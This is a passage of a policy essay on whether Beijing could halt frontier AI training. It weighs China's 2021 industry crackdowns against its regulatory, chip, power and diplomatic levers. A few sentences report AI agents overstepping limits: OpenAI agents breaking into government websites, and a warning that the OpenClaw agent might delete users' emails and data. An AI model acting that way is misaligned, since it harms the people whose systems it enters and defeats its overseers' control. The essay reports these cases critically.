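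In the opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could cut off the flow of open models. None of this would stop a company from training a larger model at home. The thresholds could still be useful in a halt, because a company applying them has to work out how much computing each model used and whether sensitive data went into it. Officials enforcing a limit on training would need the same records for every large model, including those that never leave the country.

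### Keeping researchers in the country

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. Two weeks later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that the company was holding their passports. During the review of the Manus deal, officials told two of the company's founders not to leave China, according to the Financial Times.

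These reports rely on unnamed sources, and they describe advice and individual restrictions rather than a published rule. Travel limits don't slow work inside China, and they may even help it by keeping talented people there. In a halt, however, they would make it much harder for AI researchers to continue their work abroad, as bitcoin miners did in 2021, though researchers could still send ideas or code to colleagues overseas.

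### Chips, data centres and electricity

Officials have repeatedly told companies which chips to buy, usually without publishing anything. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officers were told that Nvidia's more powerful H200 could not enter the country, but within weeks Beijing approved a first batch.

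The January reversal shows how quickly the government can open or close this supply. The government has aimed to build up Chinese chipmakers while giving developers enough computing power to compete. Cutting off new chips altogether would delay larger models, but companies would keep the chips they already owned and continue any training runs in progress.

Cutting off electricity worked against bitcoin mines, and the NDRC could extend its 2021 ban on supplying power to miners to cover AI training. Provincial governments also decide what data centres pay for power. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered to cut bills by up to half for data centres running on Chinese chips, after companies including ByteDance and Alibaba complained that these chips used more electricity than Nvidia's. Officials used cheaper power to make their own chip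 policy easier to bear, which was another success for the companies.

Cutting the power is a crude way to stop AI training, especially at the scale of Chinese companies' runs. The largest so far used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speeds assumed for Grok 4 in the previous section, 10,000 chips would take about 66 days to complete it and would draw about 15 megawatts. A large data centre might have that much capacity in one hall and run hospital records and online shops in the next. A power cut could shut those down too, whereas a bitcoin mine housed nothing else. Officials would do better to order the operator to stop the run and then check that it has stopped. Cities could also ask operators to sign a pledge about training, like Shanghai's pledge on mining.

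Chinese developers also do some of their training abroad. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Chinese electricity companies cannot switch off data centres in other countries. Announcement 48 would widen this gap, because it offers near-automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas.

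An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will, if it works, move more Chinese AI training to places where Beijing can turn it off. The rule requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing in foreign data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, and that capacity in China couldn't fill the gap. This is a worst case, and the company is looking for computing power in Europe.

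| Control | Who holds it | What it can stop | Use so far | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | CAC | Release to the Chinese public | Routine since 2023 | None directly |
| Human-like AI rules | CAC and four other bodies | Emotional companion services | In force since July 2026 | None directly |
| Investment approval | NDRC and commerce ministry | Foreign purchases and funding | Manus; US investors | Slows start-ups short of money |
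| Technology export rules | Commerce and science ministries | Transfers of weights and code abroad | Registration in force; bans and licences proposed | None directly |
| Travel limits | Various authorities and employers | Researchers leaving | Reported since 2025 | None |
| Chip guidance | CAC, NDRC and customs | Purchases of new chips | Against Nvidia since 2025 | Delays larger runs |
| Electricity | NDRC, provinces and power companies | Power to a site | Against bitcoin mines | Stops a run inside China |

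Officials would probably use the controls in the table's last row only if a company disobeyed. China has few frontier developers, and all of them depend on the government for registrations, licences, chips and permission to raise money. Officials could summon the developers' executives, as they did Ant's in 2020, and tell them to stop. They would not need a law on AI training to do this. The companies would have good reason to obey, because even the controls that can't directly stop a training run could ruin a company that refused.

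### Adding catastrophic risks to existing rules

A summons works for a single decision, but lasting limits on dangerous models need standards and tests. Zhang and colleagues propose adding these to China's existing systems. The country's emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI followed that September. Most Chinese AI rules, however, deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than disasters.

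The proposal relies on frontier safety policies, documents in which a developer names dangerous abilities its models might acquire and commits to precautions for each. A policy might say that if a model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will restrict access to it and protect its weights from theft. The CAC would register a new model only if its developer had such a policy and had tested the model for these abilities. Companies would submit the policy with the documents they already file, and the list of 31 risks would grow to include some catastrophic ones.

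A February 2024 draft of the registration standard told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves or help to make chemical and biological weapons. Voluntary promises have achieved less. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

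The Chinese state can react quickly to an AI product it considers risky. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. By March central regulators had restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might delete important emails and data. These restrictions applied to the state's own organisations, which are much easier to control than private developers.

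If the aim is a halt, the proposal's main weakness is that registration comes after training, when the dangerous model already exists. Companies that don't release their models to the public are also exempt. A safety policy could promise to stop development at some threshold, but Anthropic dropped a promise of that kind in February 2026, citing competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that tests can miss unforeseen dangers and that companies checking themselves may underreport problems.

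Chinese officials have shown some interest in acting earlier. In November 2026 the NDRC said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers and wanted security measures built in during development, according to Ding and Anderson. In September the CAC had published a third version of its AI safety framework, which Mills says extends to agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance that companies could legally ignore, though such guidance in China sometimes becomes a mandatory standard. The State Council has said several times that it is drafting an AI law, but the legislature had not passed one by summer 2026.

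### Regulators without independence

China has no independent regulator that can stop a training run when ministers want it to continue, though many proposals for limiting AI depend on one. The CAC, the NDRC and the ministries all answer to the party's leaders. The state also invests in AI companies and buys from them. An official who found that a favoured laboratory had broken a limit would have to report it to superiors who might want the laboratory to succeed.

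Local governments also have reason to protect AI companies, because a successful one brings a city investment and prestige. During the campaign against smog in the 2010s, officials in northern China protected their steel mills and power stations, and Beijing eventually sent its own inspection teams to get round them. A halt on AI training would probably need central inspectors from the start.

Chinese regulators' lack of independence also makes them fast. Financial regulators stopped Ant's listing within a day because nobody inside the system could delay them. An independent agency would have had to give reasons, hear the company's objections and perhaps defend itself in court. The lack of independence is therefore a weak objection to the claim that China could start a halt. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that China could sustain one, because the same regulators would have to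 step aside if the leaders changed their minds.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial answer. Its safety regulator is part of the environment ministry and is no more independent than the CAC, but it has specialist staff, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civilian facilities. Outside inspectors can't force a government to keep its word, but they can make it harder for a regulator to quietly overlook a violation, provided China's leaders let them in.

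## Why a strategic technology is harder to halt than a disfavoured industry

China's leaders could probably stop the country's few frontier developers from training larger models, at least for a while. People who think they might actually do it often point to 2021. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. In 2021 the leaders accepted large losses to get what they wanted from three industries.
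2. Once they had decided, officials acted within weeks.
3. Companies that the state had favoured, such as Alibaba and Ant, had to give way too.
4. The state has at least as much power over AI developers as it had over miners, tutors and platforms.
5. The leaders could come to see frontier AI as they saw those industries, as something that did more harm than good.

In late 2024, The Diplomat recalled how regulators had "swiftly crushed" Ant's listing and concluded that readers should expect more intervention in AI, "both to progress the next DeepSeek and to slow the next OpenAI". This is hardly a forecast of a halt, since the company it expects Beijing to slow is American. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from censorship that if the party can make companies test their models for 31 kinds of risk, it can "absolutely" make them write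 safety policies and test whether the models help with biological weapons. This is convincing, but a company can complete such paperwork and tests while it trains its next model.

Chinese officials left most AI work alone during the 2021 crackdowns. SenseTime, a leader in facial recognition, listed its shares in Hong Kong that December, thirteen months after regulators stopped Ant's listing. A forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have expected AI progress in China to slow, because companies that had seemed safe from regulators no longer were.

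### Losses, speed and favoured companies

China's leaders could not have known in July 2021 how much the tutoring ban would hurt the economy, but they kept it even as youth unemployment rose sharply. This is good evidence that they will accept economic damage for a policy they care about.

The 2021 crackdowns hurt jobs, tax revenue and share prices, but they gave no rival government an advantage. When miners left, Americans earned more of the world's new bitcoin, but Beijing lost nothing it valued. No foreign tutoring chain moved ahead of China's. If Chinese laboratories stopped and American ones carried on, China would lose ground every month, including in military and hacking abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in June that the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, along with greater capital and computing power, had helped American companies regain some of their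 advantage.

Rivalry with the United States was even an argument for the crackdown in 2021. The economist Andy Xie, in *The Trojan horse threat behind China's tutoring and tech crackdown*, described tutoring and internet companies as powerful enough to destabilise society and party rule during a contest with America. On that view, restraining them made China stronger. The same argument is much harder to make for giving up frontier AI while the United States has it.

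Officials acted quickly in 2021, but only after years of tolerance. Financial regulators had wanted the mines closed since January 2018. The speed of enforcement is therefore weak evidence of how soon the leaders would decide to stop AI. Timing also matters more with AI, because a finished model can be copied.

The speed of the crackdowns also depended on local governments, and many of them now have a stake in AI. Inner Mongolia, for example, began closing bitcoin mines before the national order, but in December 2023 it hosted a competition for general AI that drew more than 120 companies, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). The host city, Ulanqab, has attracted data-centre investment from Apple and Huawei. Anhui province ran a similar contest, with subsidies worth millions of dollars for some winning projects that settled there.

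Local support for AI companies could slow a halt but probably wouldn't prevent it. Counties also protected bitcoin mines until tolerating them could harm an official's career. If China's leaders made halting frontier AI a campaign priority, provincial party secretaries would have the same reason to stop protecting AI companies.

The treatment of Alibaba and Ant shows that size and fame don't protect a company. It is weaker evidence about how China treats technologies, because officials never tried to end online shopping or mobile payments. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2021, named after-school tutoring and the platform economy among the areas to restrain, as Fortune (2021) noted that November. The same plan put AI first on its list of frontier technologies to support. Fortune attributed the crackdown partly to a wish for a different kind of technology from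 Alibaba's consumer apps.

AI companies took over some of the tutoring business. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, launched a learning tablet on 15 July 2021, nine days before the Double Reduction policy. The Wire China (2024) described companies like iFlytek as taking over from the tutors. If the crackdowns were partly meant to move money and engineers towards technologies such as AI, they are weak evidence that Beijing would stop AI.

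The claim about the state's power over developers is the safest of the five, because a handful of companies need its permission to release models, buy chips and take foreign money. But officials have often used this power to protect AI companies. In Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, they reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters to leave its staff alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The government did not protect the teachers at New Oriental, a tutoring company, in this way.

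So the argument depends mostly on whether the leaders could come to see frontier AI as a harm.

### AI in the national plans

China's 2017 plan for AI aimed to lead the world by 2030. Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American 38 percent. Governments at various levels were already creating an average of 238 venture funds a year, and the plan directed these funds towards AI. Many of them invested in inland areas that private investors avoided, so support for AI spread well beyond Beijing and Shenzhen.

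In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI+ plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reads the plan as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, has become a national goal. He notes that the city of Beijing backed an AGI institute in 2020 and that Shanghai opened its own programme in April 2025. Also in April 2025, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

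Johnson is right that China's leaders want strong models as well as useful apps. But he may be reading too much into the term "AGI", because the Chinese phrase for it also covers general-purpose AI. Many of the competitions and programmes he lists aim to use large models in factories and offices. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie see AI+ more as a rallying cry than a detailed policy.

A halt to larger training runs would leave most of the AI+ plan's targets within reach, because a factory in Liaoning, a hospital or a county government can meet its target with a model that already exists. It would conflict much more with the 2017 goal of world leadership and with Xi's instruction to win the advantage.

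A place in a national plan also protects companies less than it seems to. AI+ takes its name from Internet+, a campaign that began in 2015 and celebrated the kind of company that regulators were punishing five years later. China's leaders had turned against the companies while still supporting the internet, and a similar turn against AI developers would redirect AI development rather than halt it.

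In July 2025 Xi cautioned local governments against investing too much in AI. A month later an official of the NDRC, the planning commission, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach, according to Fortune (2025). The wording resembles the "disorderly capital expansion" of the Ant case, but here officials feared that every province would build the same data centres, as provinces had done with electric-car factories, and that prices would collapse. They wanted provinces to stop wasting money on AI, which is a reason to build fewer data centres but not to train smaller models.

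### When the leaders tighten control

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. They find that China's leaders tighten control when they think the country is technologically strong and its economy can bear it, and loosen control when they think the country is behind.

| Era | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% | Heavy investment and few rules |
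| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; action against platforms |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI; delay to a general AI law |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Labels for AI content, closer watch on researchers, and the AI+ plan |

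The pattern fits well, but it was proposed after the fact, and two causes can fairly easily be made to fit four periods. It is most persuasive on the switch in late 2022, when ChatGPT embarrassed a leadership that had believed Chinese AI was level with America's. The phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" became popular in party circles, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it in an analysis of the new rules.

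If the pattern holds, 2026 is a bad time for a halt, because China's leaders would be most willing to restrain AI when they felt secure about it, and they now have reason to feel insecure. Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. A Chinese leader would conclude from those figures that China needs to catch up.

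Even in the Crackdown Era, when control was tightest, officials limited what AI could show people but not the training of models. They required recommendation software to spread "positive energy", a rule too vague to enforce, and made platforms let users switch off personal recommendations.

A good reply to this is that Beijing has slowed AI products for political reasons even when it was behind. In a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese developers faced a "far more stringent" environment than American ones. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, but the general public could not use it until the end of August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. China's leaders accepted a delay of more than five months to a strategic product to keep it from giving politically unacceptable answers.

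The essay aimed to calm American fears that regulation at home would give China the lead. CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a summary by the Washington research centre where Helen Toner works, stresses how far Chinese models lagged and how much they relied on American research. Those claims have held up poorly. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post written after DeepSeek's success, collects confident predictions that China would not matter in advanced AI, some of them based on the party's desire for control. One reply defends the predictions, arguing that China was in fact short of computing power and its leaders did value stability.

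Both of those things were true, and Chinese AI still reached the frontier, most likely because the controls fell on releases. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 paper attributes the continued innovation to the way the government regulated AI. Even the delay to releases was short, as the CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and another 238 in 2024. Ernie Bot's five-month delay and the progress since then are therefore evidence that Beijing will hold back a product and can do so without holding back the technology.

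### A serious accident

In Angela Zhang's theory, a spell of lax regulation ends when a crisis reaches the top leaders, and a halt to AI could also come about this way. An AI accident that killed people or crippled a city's power supply would be such a crisis, and the leaders could react to it without changing their general view of AI.

China has paused a strategic industry before. In March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It did so even though nuclear power had ambitious national targets and the accident had happened in another country. Work continued on reactors already under construction. A year and a half later, in October 2012, the State Council let new projects resume under stricter rules and only at coastal sites.

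No country was going to overtake China by building reactors while it paused, which weakens the comparison. An accident at an American laboratory might persuade Beijing that its own laboratories were safer and should continue. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal and several American government pages. Beijing did not respond by restricting Chinese training runs. An accident inside China, with Chinese victims, would be a much better test of Zhang's theory, but none on that scale has occurred.

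### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

In April 2025 the Politburo held only its second study session on AI, and its first since 2018, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Xi spoke there of winning the advantage, but he also warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. The two remarks are compatible if he sees safety as part of doing AI well, which is how most official documents present it.

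The party's plenum of July 2024 called for a system of AI safety supervision. The Diplomat described the plenum as listing rogue AI among the most serious threats to China's future, which is much stronger than the call itself. Officials have since set up a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which was launched in Paris in February 2025. They have also begun work on monitoring and emergency response.

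Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than the country's leaders. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Both men work at Tsinghua University and have no power to impose a ban, but neither is a dissident. Their signatures show at least that a well-connected Chinese scientist can call for one in public.

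Other critics worry about the economy. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes academics, engineers and commentators who doubt that AI will rescue it and fear that relying on AI too much could make structural problems worse. If AI took large numbers of jobs from young people, this kind of criticism might move the leaders more than warnings about superintelligence, since the Double Reduction tutoring crackdown began with complaints about family life.

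Some people have long suspected that China talks about AI safety only because it has little to lose by doing so. In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, an online debate started by DMMF, one participant with almost a decade's experience of China called such talk "sour grapes". The participant argued that China was far behind and so gave up nothing by promising restraint, and that if it were close to AGI it would boast of leading the world instead. In a partial test of this argument, China's leaders did begin to boast after DeepSeek's success, but they also kept warning of risks. China still has much less computing power than America, though, so Beijing would give up less than Washington by holding back.

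Xi's main message to other countries has been that AI should be shared. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he encouraged countries to use open-source models and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi wants developing countries to build on Chinese models, and a halt would take away what he has promised them.

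### Talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. Singer and Sheehan explain that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats with other priorities.

The two governments tried again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, according to the White House announcement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and neither mentions limits on training.

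On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said both countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be the most concrete commitment so far, but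 it rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. Xi's quoted words are more general and don't mention weapons.

At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that same day, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also describes new friction over American limits on chip sales. It quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought progress between the two sides would be much easier on farm trade than on AI.

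The dialogue is still some evidence that Beijing's leaders think AI risks matter, because they agreed to hold it with a rival that was restricting their supply of chips. It is not evidence that they would stop developing frontier AI.

### Three different requests

Foreign governments and campaigners could ask China to halt frontier AI unilaterally, to halt it if the United States does the same, or to ban one dangerous practice. The 2021 crackdowns have different implications for each request.

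#### Halting alone

The mining ban is the closest precedent for a unilateral halt. China gave up the world's largest share of an industry and let other countries take it. But the leaders did not want that industry, so although the ban is evidence that they could carry out a halt, it is almost no evidence that they would choose one. Every reason in the national plans favours continuing to develop AI, and so does the gap in computing power. Only a severe accident in China, or a belief among the leaders that AI was about to escape their control, seems likely to outweigh those reasons.

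#### Halting together

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses a simple game to show how much depends on what the other side does. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A country that builds loses 1 point. If either country builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 points. If there is no catastrophe, a country that built alone takes 10 points from the other. The table gives China's average result.

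| | United States stops | United States builds |
|---|---|---|
| China stops | 0 | −10 |
| China builds | −1 | −6 |

China does better by stopping if the United States stops (0 against −1) and by building if the United States builds (−6 against −10). The same is true for the United States, so each country's best choice is to copy the other.

A country that builds alone earns 9 points minus 20 times the chance of catastrophe, so if that chance is below 45 percent, each country builds whatever the other does. Above 90 percent, each halts even if the other builds. Between 45 and 90 percent, a halt can hold if both countries stop, but a country that stops alone does worse than if it had built.

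The range is much wider if the leaders think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 points instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile once its chance reached about 8 percent (9 ÷ 110). A government would then need only a moderate fear of AI to accept a matched halt. The upper limit stays at 90 percent, because Grace's game assumes that one country's restraint doesn't make a catastrophe less likely while the other builds. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a race between two countries leaves both less time for safety work.

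Grace also makes a point that American debates tend to miss. If only the fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. China would have less to lose from such a deal. The largest Chinese training run so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI used some 25 times as much for Grok 4. A shared limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let Chinese developers make their largest run five times bigger, but would bar American developers from repeating their largest runs of 2025. Washington would therefore probably refuse it, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would refuse milder limits too.

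Such a deal might at first need only the United States and China to sign it. Gregory and Hammond argue in American Affairs that no other country can muster the talent, data, energy and computing power to compete at the frontier.

A matched halt could also break down later. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, predicts that China would have less reason to stay in a proposed 20-year moratorium as it learned to make its own advanced chips, because sanctions would threaten it less. The essay compares this with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested nuclear weapons, and with the United States, which left the treaty limiting missile defences when it wanted to build them. It still argues that the United States and the leading laboratories may be a bigger obstacle than China.

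The 2021 crackdowns are weak evidence of whether China would keep an international agreement to halt frontier AI, because Beijing negotiated none of them with another government. They do show that it could enforce its side on its own companies, which is a smaller but necessary part of any deal.

#### Banning one practice

The 2021 crackdowns are most useful on this question because officials were good at forbidding one part of an activity while protecting the rest. They banned bitcoin mining but spared blockchain and cloud computing. Alibaba stopped demanding exclusivity from merchants but kept its online shops.

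Beijing has done the same with biotechnology, which it considers strategic and has long included in its national plans. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace mentions the case as an example of a technology that countries have barely pursued, even without a treaty, although it might make them more competitive. China gave up little by banning the practice, because other governments disapproved of it too and researchers could still edit the genes of plants, animals and adult patients.

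A ban on letting AI decide to launch weapons would have much the same advantages, if Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right. Generals in both countries would rather keep that decision themselves. A ban on AI systems that design their own successors without human supervision would be harder to keep, because a laboratory that broke it would move faster than its rivals, and an inspector would have to work out whether people or an AI had written the code.
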